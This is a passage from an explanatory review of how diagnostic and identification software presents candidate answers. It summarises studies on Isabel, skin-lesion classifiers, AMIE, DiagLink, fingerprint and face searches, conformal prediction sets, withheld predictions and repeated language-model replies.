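This result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, because the confidence interval runs from a drop of nearly 5 percentage points to a rise of just over 4. The measure was also imprecise. When senior physicians reviewed the records of 100 patients, they found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of those the measure had flagged and in 4% of the rest. Many of the flagged patients therefore had problems that no list of diagnoses could have prevented. The diagnosis itself changed for 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

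The doctors' records suggest that the list did little to broaden their thinking. They recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of the patients they diagnosed with Isabel and 78% of those they diagnosed without it. They may have considered Isabel's suggestions and ruled them out before writing anything down. Hautz and colleagues left it to a later paper to report how often Isabel's list included the final diagnosis, so these results don't show whether the list lacked the right answer or the doctors overlooked it.

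Hautz and colleagues offer several reasons why a program that helps with written cases might not help in a hospital. A written case includes all the relevant information, whereas emergency doctors have to collect it, often while looking after several patients and being interrupted. If they never ask about a long flight or examine a swollen leg, a list may not make up for the missing information. In these hospitals, residents also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may have caught the errors that Isabel could have prevented.

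Timing is a less convincing explanation. Hautz and colleagues cite the Canadian experiment as evidence that Isabel works better when used early. In that experiment, early use produced longer lists, but the right diagnosis appeared on more lists when Isabel was used late.

Doctors in the Swiss trial opened the program because nurses reminded them to. Without reminders, doctors may not open it, since a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no obvious reason to ask for a list. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which junior doctors treating children looked at Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time.

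Reading a list can also lead people to drop something useful. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), users added at least one clinically important diagnosis after consulting Isabel in 94 of 751 case episodes, and they never deleted one. But in 44 episodes they removed important tests they had planned. A study that measured only diagnoses would not have detected these removals.

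### Forms of AI output for skin lesions

How software presents candidates may matter as much as which ones it includes. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. The AI was an image classifier, a much older kind of system than today's language models.

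| Help | What people saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI cancer risk | One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | Images the AI found similar, with their diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Human votes | How often earlier human raters chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

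The cancer risk was not enough to identify the diagnosis, since two malignant lesions can have different diagnoses. The similar images provided evidence without a recommendation, which supporters of the third position favour. People had to infer the diagnosis from these images, took more than three times as long as with the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues note that presenting similar images differently might work better.

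Seeing the AI's probabilities for seven diagnoses helped people a great deal and took very little time, but they mostly used the list as a single recommendation. Although all seven diagnoses were on the screen every time, people who changed their minds switched almost exclusively to the top one. When people kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. The lower-ranked diagnoses seem to have reassured people who had already thought of them and seldom led anyone to a new answer.

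People who saw the probabilities were about as accurate as the AI, which averaged 77.7% across the seven categories. Nobody saw the AI's top diagnosis by itself, so the experiment can't show whether the other six diagnoses contributed to the gain.

In another experiment, the researchers altered the probabilities for some images where the AI had favoured the right diagnosis, so that a randomly chosen wrong one ranked first. Among 155 people, accuracy typically rose by 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities but fell by 6.3 with the altered ones. Experts lost accuracy too. The right diagnosis was still on the screen, and people had often chosen it themselves a few seconds earlier, but the false recommendation led them to abandon it.

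This test was harsher than most real AI errors would be. An AI tends to go wrong on ambiguous images, where it may rank the right diagnosis a close second. The researchers instead took lesions that the AI had recognised correctly and made it appear confident in a wrong diagnosis. Their result shows how strongly a misleading ranking can influence people, but it probably overstates how often they would overlook a plausible runner-up.

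Confidence and experience affected who benefited. Experts gained about 13 percentage points on images where they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but nothing where they were confident, because they were usually already right. The least experienced people changed their first diagnosis 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for experts, and they tended to accept the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs, even if they had been confident. A second candidate diagnosis is most useful to someone who can tell whether it fits, but the people who most need help are the least able to do that.

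### Lists from language models

Language models can read a whole case report, so their lists should be more relevant than lists based on a few typed symptoms. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis, on 302 unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of 20 clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided. Both then revised their lists using search engines and medical reference works, and one could also question AMIE. The researchers compared AMIE with GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the experiments, so both models are well behind current systems.

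| | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |

Clinicians using AMIE listed the right diagnosis 7.3 percentage points more often than clinicians using search, but ranked it first only 0.9 points more often. When AMIE's own first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down its list 42% of the time. Clinicians who picked out even some of those diagnoses while keeping AMIE's correct first choices would have outperformed it, but clinicians using AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first less often than AMIE did alone.

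Some right answers that clinicians seem to have overlooked when using AMIE may never have appeared on their screens. AMIE's own score depends on its full list of ten answers, but the clinicians questioned it in a chat, asking roughly three questions per case, and did not necessarily see the whole list.

The comparison with search may also understate AMIE's value, because the clinicians who used AMIE started about 5 percentage points behind. After using AMIE, clinicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of about 21 points. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8 points. Both groups spent a little over seven minutes revising each list.

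A correct diagnosis ranked fifth can still be useful, because it may prompt the doctor to order the test that confirms it. But until someone follows it up, the patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis ranked first, and AMIE was hardly better than a search engine at getting that one right.

DiagLink, a more recent system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a database of medical facts, interviews the patient by chat and then shows the physician three candidate diagnoses with supporting evidence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested it in *DIAGLINK* (2026) with 12 physicians and 12 people playing patients. Each physician saw one patient with DiagLink, one with a version that hid its diagnoses until the physician explicitly confirmed, and one with a plainer system. In the plainer system, physicians questioned the patient by text and could consult the same language model.

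| Twelve cases with each system | First choice right | Right diagnosis in top three | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer system | 7 | 9 | 18.6 minutes |
| DiagLink | 9 | 11 | 7.8 minutes |
| DiagLink, diagnoses hidden at first | 10 | 11 | 9.8 minutes |

Two more right answers in 12 cases is very weak evidence. McNemar's test, the usual test for such paired results, uses only the cases that physicians got right with one system and wrong with the other. Suppose there were just two of these and both favoured DiagLink. If the systems were equally good, both cases would still favour the same system half the time. For the result to reach the usual standard of significance, at least six of the 12 cases would have had to differ, all in DiagLink's favour.

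The claim that DiagLink's suggestions do not anchor physicians to a first impression also rests on too few cases. Zhou and colleagues compared the 9 right answers with the 10 from the version that hid its diagnoses, got a p-value of 1.00, and concluded that there was no noticeable anchoring. But a sample this small could not have revealed a moderate effect in either direction. Anchoring causes errors when the software's first diagnosis is wrong, so a proper test would need many such cases.

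DiagLink saved much more time, but little of that saving came from showing the candidate diagnoses. The version that hid them at first was already 8.8 minutes faster than the plainer system, and showing them immediately saved only two more minutes. A likelier reason for the saving is that DiagLink had collected the patient's history beforehand, while physicians using the plainer system had to type their questions and wait for replies.

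Physicians seemed able to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, their trust averaged 81 for right diagnoses and 30 for wrong ones. However, they could also see DiagLink's likelihood scores, which averaged 67 for right diagnoses and 36 for wrong ones. The physicians may have judged the candidates themselves, or they may have partly followed the scores.

### From "the list contains it" to "the clinician is helped"

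A list's coverage, or how often it includes the right answer, may not show how much the list helps its users. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) presents a small language model that runs offline on an ordinary laptop, built for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa where one clinician may see 80 to 120 patients a day. When tested by itself on ten cases, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in eight and among its first three in all ten. The paper describes a list like this as "a genuine decision-support capability", because it spares a hurried clinician from having to think up the possibilities.

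The ten-case test does not establish that, because no clinician took part, so it provides no estimate of s. It gives only a rough estimate of C, with a confidence interval of 72% to 100%. Coverage could well be lower in a real clinic, because the test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. The GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study had lists that always included the correct diagnosis, yet they still gave the wrong one in 31% of cases, even though they were not seeing 100 patients a day.

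A clinician with three plausible diagnoses usually needs the right question or test to choose between them. Aletheia recommended the right tests only 20% of the time, its worst result on any task, although Walusimbi and colleagues note that the scoring counted some acceptable tests as wrong. They also acknowledge that ten cases are too few and plan a study of at least 500, with clinicians at several sites.

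### Fingerprints and faces

Candidate lists are routine in forensic identification. A fingerprint examiner enters a mark from a crime scene, and the software searches a database for the most similar prints and ranks them. Although a patient with symptoms nearly always has some condition to diagnose, the person who left a mark may not be in the database. The software still returns the closest candidates, so "none of these" is often the right answer. An examiner who expects a match may then accept a print that merely looks similar.

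In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues reported an experiment with 23 fingerprint examiners. The researchers added 3,680 prepared lists, averaging 15 prints each, to the examiners' normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners spent less time on prints lower down the list and were more likely to miss a match there, either ruling it out or calling the comparison inconclusive. They were most likely to identify the wrong person from a print near the top, and sometimes did so when the matching print was further down the same list.

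Concentrating on the top of the list is reasonable if the software usually ranks the match first, but it causes errors when the match is further down, which is the only time the lower entries matter. The people who classified skin lesions behaved similarly, so professional training does not seem to remove the tendency to favor the first entry.

Shuffling the candidates would remove the cue from their order, but users would have to check more of them carefully. Kostopoulou and colleagues put their diagnoses in a random order for each GP because they feared that doctors would ignore those at the bottom of the list. In the later study with actors, the software put common diseases first and reordered the list as GPs entered symptoms, and accuracy improved by a similar amount to the earlier study. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the order mattered.

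Finding the right answer is even harder when the list contains faces. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software compares the applicant's photograph with a large database and returns the most similar faces, and the user decides whether any of them shows the applicant. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Such lists are difficult because the software has already excluded everyone who looks obviously different, so the user may have to find the applicant among several lookalikes or recognise that none of them is the applicant.

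Face-recognition software has improved greatly since then, so the right face should now come first more often. But a better search of a larger database can also find strangers who look more like the applicant and are harder to reject. Higher coverage therefore doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes by users.

White and colleagues also found that passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience in comparing faces, outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points. People may learn little from years of using a list if they rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. The examiners' advantage could come from their training or from natural ability, because people with a talent for recognising faces may be more likely to get the job.

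## How many candidates to show, and whether the number should vary

A fixed list of three diagnoses is too long when the findings clearly point to pneumonia, and may be too short when they fit six diseases. Prediction sets avoid this by varying in length. Designers usually build them with conformal prediction, which works with any program that gives each possible answer a probability. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the method checks them against cases with known answers.

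### Setting the cut-off

The designer starts with held-out cases, which the program did not learn from. Each gets a score of one minus the probability that the program gave to the true answer. A score of 0.05 means that the program strongly favoured the true answer, and a score of 0.90 means that it gave that answer only a 10% chance. The designer ranks the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the cut-off the score at rank

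k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

Here n is the number of held-out cases, a is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new patient, the program scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and shows all those that score no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the designer accepts a miss rate of 0.2 and nine held-out cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. The program therefore shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

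| Probabilities for a new patient | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia 0.85, heart failure 0.10, embolism 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| Pneumonia 0.40, embolism 0.35, heart failure 0.25 | Pneumonia, embolism |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten scores. In eight of those ten positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the list has an 80% chance of including the true diagnosis.

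A stricter target requires more cases. With nine cases and a miss rate of 0.05, the formula requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to show every possible diagnosis. The program needs at least 19 cases before it can leave any out.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over patients and does not hold for each one. If the probabilities in the table are accurate, the first patient's list has an 85% chance of including the right diagnosis, and the second patient's list, though longer, has only a 75% chance. The gap can be much wider. A method with 90% coverage might include the right answer for 78 of 80 easy patients and only 12 of 20 hard ones. Most of the software's errors occur in hard cases, so a method can meet its average target and still often leave out the right answer when doctors most need the list.

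*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that a standard method met its overall target on a collection of medical images but fell short on the most uncertain ones. The method gave two or more answers for only 10 of 17,778 images, so users would hardly ever have seen an alternative.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of held-out cases a designer might collect. With nine cases, there is about a one in five chance that the cut-off will cover fewer than 70% of future patients. With 1,000, coverage will almost always be within 3 percentage points of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore concludes that the method is valuable when the held-out sample is large enough.

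Finally, the counting argument fails if new patients differ from the old ones. If a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating a different population, the lists could miss the right answer far more often than the stated rate, and nothing on the doctor's screen would show it.

When the method works, it can give users a chance to catch many errors. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which tested models that classify cancers, the prediction set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the top answer was wrong. For one tumour, the set included two subtypes with different levels of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which could prompt a doctor to order another HER2 test. But the 79.7% figure measures only what the sets contained. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels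 that several experts gave to the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

Even a good set omits the probability of each diagnosis, which the doctor needs. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 produce the same two-item list as 0.40 and 0.35, although the second diagnosis is half as likely as the first in one case and nearly as likely in the other. A doctor deciding whether to scan for a clot has to weigh its probability against the harm of missing it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that decision theory does not fully specify the best way to act on a prediction set. Accurate probabilities would give the doctor clearer guidance, if the software could supply them.

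### Varying lists against fixed ones

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the number of candidates helps. In the main experiment, 450 participants each did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or identifying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a body of water. Each task had either 10 or 20 possible answers.

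For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw prediction sets. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what it was. They did not show the model's ranking or its probabilities.

People shown prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people shown fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people shown fixed lists. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so people also had less to read. This made them significantly faster at classifying names, but not at the other two tasks.

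The prediction sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often, so the improvement came mainly from how people used them. In the emotion task, the prediction sets contained the right answer 92% of the time. Even if every correct response came from the set, people chose the right answer in at most 64% of the cases where the set included it. For the fixed lists, the limit is 59%.

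This experiment does not show that prediction sets are better than a single recommendation, because no group saw only the top answer every time. The sets helped most when they contained one answer, which made them the same as a single recommendation. In those cases, people with the fixed list saw that answer plus two less likely ones. Part of the gain may therefore be evidence for showing one answer when the model is confident.

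The model's own accuracy also makes it doubtful that the sets would have beaten a single recommendation on every task. Its top answer was right 67.2% of the time on emotions and 91.1% on names, and people with prediction sets did worse than that on both tasks. They would have been more accurate if they had seen only the top answer and always accepted it. On the photographs, however, people beat the model's 83.3% even without help.

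In a follow-up with another 50 people, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77 while aiming for the same coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but fewer of the sets had just one answer. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it for statistical significance.

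### One answer, ten answers or a varying number

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. Four of each person's images were ordinary photographs. The other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost effects, which made them unlike the images used to set the cut-off for including labels in the prediction set.

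Overall, people got 41% right without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. Results differed widely between types of image. The table gives the researchers' estimates for some of these types. "Easy" and "hard" describe how well the model handled the image.

| Type of image | Average length of set | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
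| Distorted, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, prediction sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. The model's top answer was right for every easy image in the experiment, so each additional label gave users another wrong answer to choose. Defenders of the single recommendation would predict this result.

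The second row is the best evidence here that a list of varying length works better than a single answer. On ordinary photographs that were hard for the model, people shown the shorter prediction sets were almost 19 percentage points more accurate than people shown only the top answer. They were also more accurate than people shown the top ten answers, but that difference is less certain because the ranges of plausible values overlap. When the sets for hard photographs were longer, averaging 52 labels, people using them were only 52.8% accurate.

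On hard distorted images, the top answer was nearly always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. The prediction sets grew longer, so they still contained the right label for 90% of the images. The top ten labels contained it for 60% of the images with shorter sets, which averaged 30 labels, and 20% of those with longer sets, which averaged 91. People shown the longer sets did about as well as people with no help.

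The sets kept their coverage partly because of the images the researchers selected. In other samples of distorted images, the researchers found coverage of about 80%, and a different kind of unfamiliar image could lower it further. The displays also differed in more than length, since the top answer and the top ten came with probabilities and the prediction sets did not. This difference may explain some of the sets' disadvantage on easy images.

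People's descriptions of how they worked give some support to the worry that a list ends the search too early. About 60% of those who saw only the top answer mentioned using a map of related labels to look for a better match, compared with about a quarter of those who saw lists. Staying within the list was sensible for ordinary photographs, since it nearly always contained the right label, but with the hard distorted images, people who stayed within a list of ten were often choosing among ten wrong answers.

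Fewer such tests have involved professionals. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave cardiologists sets of possible readings for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The sets significantly improved diagnostic accuracy, especially in complex cases (by 0.53 standard deviations) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (by 0.67). Adding a written explanation suited to the case improved accuracy further. These gains fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that sets are most useful in hard cases. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the cardiologists caught more wrong answers or accepted more right ones.

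### When another candidate is worth adding

Conformal prediction finds the list length that meets a chosen miss rate, but it doesn't say which miss rate leads to the best decisions. As before, C is the list's coverage, and s and u are how often users give the right answer when the list contains it and when it does not. Suppose that the next candidate has probability q of being right, and that adding it lowers s by f because there is more to read and more to confuse. Adding it raises accuracy if

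q(s − u) > (C + q)f

With the invented values C = 0.85, s = 0.70, u = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the next diagnosis is worth showing if it has more than about a 6% chance of being right. If each addition causes a loss of 5 points instead of 2 (f = 0.05), the chance has to be above 17%. The best length therefore depends on the users as well as the model, and a doctor who is likely to think of the missing diagnosis anyway (a high u) needs a shorter list.

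### Making users choose from the list

Users sometimes reject a list that contains the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues proposed preventing this by making users choose from the list, called a prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the idea with 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. The strict version let them choose only from the set, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any category. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

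The strict version led to higher accuracy at every miss rate that gave competitive results, probably because people who were free to leave the list often did so at the wrong time. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the strict version doesn't require users to learn when to trust the list.

The price is that users are certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the right answer. A doctor who recognises a clot cannot record it if the list offers only pneumonia and heart failure. In terms of the earlier formula, u falls to zero and accuracy is just Cs. If s rises by h when users have to stay on the list, the restriction pays off when

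Ch > (1 − C)u

If u is 40%, h must exceed about 2 percentage points at 95% coverage and 10 points at 80%. The restriction also makes longer lists worthwhile. In the invented example above, setting u to zero means another candidate is worth adding once its probability reaches 2.5%, rather than 6%.

One-answer sets are the most troubling for catching errors. If a doctor must choose from a list containing only "pneumonia", the software has in effect made the diagnosis. If it is wrong, the doctor may detect the error but cannot correct it. Overall accuracy can still rise, because this restriction also prevents people from abandoning correct answers. The researchers did let people choose freely when a set was empty.

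Designers can look for the best miss rate by trying several on real users. Testing each one separately would take many decisions, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use the fact that shorter sets fit inside longer ones. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from six candidates would also have picked it from any shorter version of the set that still included it. They also assume that someone who fails with three candidates that include the right answer would have failed with six. One decision therefore gives information about many set lengths.

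No experiment can test that assumption for an individual decision, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. On average, though, people in the study were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except on very easy images. The assumption is also harder to defend for diagnosis, where a wrong alternative might lead the doctor to examine the patient again.

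The same group later published two papers on the restriction. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers the harm the restriction does when people who would have been right without the system are wrong because of it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the restriction to a series of choices, which 1,600 participants made in a game about fighting wildfires.

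Neither the image study nor the wildfire game shows how doctors would cope. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) describes a small preliminary test in which a physician reviewed conditions the software had flagged as present but could not review those it had marked absent. The paper reports the software's performance at a permitted miss rate of 45%, because lower rates tended to produce many false alarms. At such a high rate, preventing physicians from reviewing unflagged conditions could be very harmful.

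### Unequal gains

A list can raise average accuracy while helping with some groups of cases more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, using 600 people and three new tasks. Participants identified someone's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or the emotion in a recorded voice. The researchers grouped the people being judged by age in the photograph task and by gender in the other two.

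In the photograph task, the odds of a right answer with ordinary prediction sets were 1.34 times as high as without help when the photograph showed a younger person, but only 1.08 times as high when it showed an older person. The sets therefore helped most with the group on which the model was already most accurate.

A common proposal for making prediction sets fair is to equalise coverage, which means setting separate cut-offs so that the right answer appears equally often for every group. In this experiment, equalising coverage made the inequality worse. In the photograph task, the odds multiplier rose slightly to 1.37 for younger people and fell to 0.91 for older people. The 0.91 would mean that the lists did harm, but it could be due to chance. The ratio between the multipliers of the most-helped and least-helped groups rose from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies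 and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices.

If the model is less accurate for one group, the software has to show more candidates for that group to reach the same coverage (the share of lists that include the right answer), and users find it harder to pick the right one from a longer list. In the photograph task, equalising coverage increased the gap between groups in average list length from 0.75 answers to 3.16. If a diagnostic program were less accurate for women, equal coverage would give doctors longer lists for female patients.

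Many of the estimates for individual groups are imprecise, but the inequality increased in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving each group lists of similar average length, or showing each group one-answer lists equally often. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that equal length and equal coverage are both rules about the lists rather than people's decisions, though equal length corresponds more closely to fair outcomes.

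Lists of equal length also have a drawback, because they will omit the right answer more often for the group on which the model is less accurate. That may matter little if users can easily think of the answer themselves, but if they must choose from the list, every omission causes an error. The experiment let people choose any answer, so its recommendation may not apply to software that limits them to the list.

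### Showing no answer

A doctor who sees a list of every possible disease learns only that the software could not narrow down the diagnosis. The software could instead display a message saying so and show no diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to support this for the hardest distorted images, where people without help did as well as people with very long lists. But the people without help had never seen the model's answers to any image. People who usually get an answer may behave differently when the software shows none.

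Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition), and a patient could have any combination of them. For each cause, the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment.

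Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw most of the scores, but where the AI was wrong, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. Clinicians had to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction might have gone either way.

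| Conditions selected for withholding | Treatment decisions right | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point drop from the no-AI cases was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed a needed treatment 42% of the time when the AI withheld its prediction, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. The results for diagnoses were similar.

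Withholding wrong predictions increased missed treatment compared with having no AI. Compared with showing those predictions, it barely changed the rate of missed treatment (42% against 41%) and greatly reduced unnecessary treatment. Withholding therefore looks better than showing a wrong answer but worse than never introducing the software, at least for these conditions.

Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient probably did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that seeing scores for the other conditions made those conditions come to mind more easily. A doctor who sees scores for pneumonia and heart failure but not for lung disease is in effect reading a shorter list, much like the mechanics who gave too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree.

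Experience with decision support tools may help users cope when the AI withholds a prediction. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments were 13 percentage points more common when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used one, the increase was 2 points. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so training people to use the software might not produce the same benefit.

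The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. The researchers also tested both AI displays against those cases but not against each other, so the 5-point advantage of withholding over showing may not be real.

The researchers gave withholding an advantage by using the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Working software has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would hide some correct answers and still display its confident mistakes. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the program gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 when the patient has a clot, the doctor will usually see pneumonia as the only answer.

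## Whether several answers from an AI assistant expose its mistakes

A diagnostic program that gives every disease a probability can use those probabilities to decide which diseases to list. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually replies in prose, and many questions people ask it have no fixed set of answers to rank. But the user can ask again, or ask another company's assistant, and see whether the replies match. Some products now do this automatically.

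### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for everything that could come next, and the software picks one option partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely option. In an example from *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong when asked which country has the highest life expectancy. Hong Kong was correct for 2023. Early choices shape what follows, so a reply that opens with "Japan" will usually go on to defend that answer.

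Someone comparing an AI assistant's replies has to pick out the few differences that affect the answer. Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions, then repeated them, reworded them or asked whether the answer was correct. When they compared 60 pairs of replies, the most common difference was only in wording. Other pairs gave the same answer with different supporting details.

If a question has one right answer and two replies conflict, at least one reply is wrong. If they agree, the user learns only that the model tends to give that answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) shows ten replies to a logic puzzle from GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa both have brothers, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two women are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has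 an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies open by naming Keira.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but asking the same question repeatedly cannot remove the rest. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, that answer will have a majority among ten replies about 97% of the time, and among a hundred replies almost every time.

Repetition does expose errors on questions where the model wavers. Suppose that a model always answers 50 of 100 two-way questions correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and is equally likely to give either answer to the other 40. Its accuracy is 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

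| Replies shown | Wrong first replies disputed, of 30 | Right first replies disputed, of 70 | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Two | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| Three | 15 | 15 | 79% |
| Ten | 20 | 20 | 83% |

Showing more than ten replies changes almost nothing. The 10 errors that the model always makes stay hidden, and conflicts between replies cast doubt on a right first reply as often as they expose a wrong one.

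Asking a different model can expose some of the hidden errors, as long as the models don't share them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. The best model answered 83.4% correctly and the median model 58.1%. Average accuracy was 98.7% on the easiest problem and 0.3% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, consulting several models would hardly ever have produced the right answer, but their wrong answers might have differed, which would have warned the user.

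### Conflicting passages about Nobel prizes

Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to such conflicts. They asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about a fifth of people in a pilot test had given the correct answer, the United Kingdom. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and then answered three comprehension questions.

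The passages came from GPT-3.5, a model far less capable than today's. The researchers edited them so that some named the United Kingdom and others Germany, with matching details. Depending on the group, the passages were all correct, all incorrect or a mix of both.

People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity 0.16 standard deviations lower than people whose passages agreed. The two groups had similar average comprehension scores. But in a regression that controlled for other factors, such as the share of passages that were right, conflict raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. The gain held for people who read two passages (0.11) but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to read closely and that many people went with the majority.

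The regression is hard to interpret because passages conflict only when some are right and some are wrong. Everyone with two conflicting passages had seen the right answer, while half the people with two matching passages had seen only the wrong answer. Controlling for the share of right passages cannot separate the effect of conflict from that of having seen the right answer. The two effects can be partly separated with three passages, because the majority can be right or wrong when passages conflict. Conflict had no significant effect in that case.

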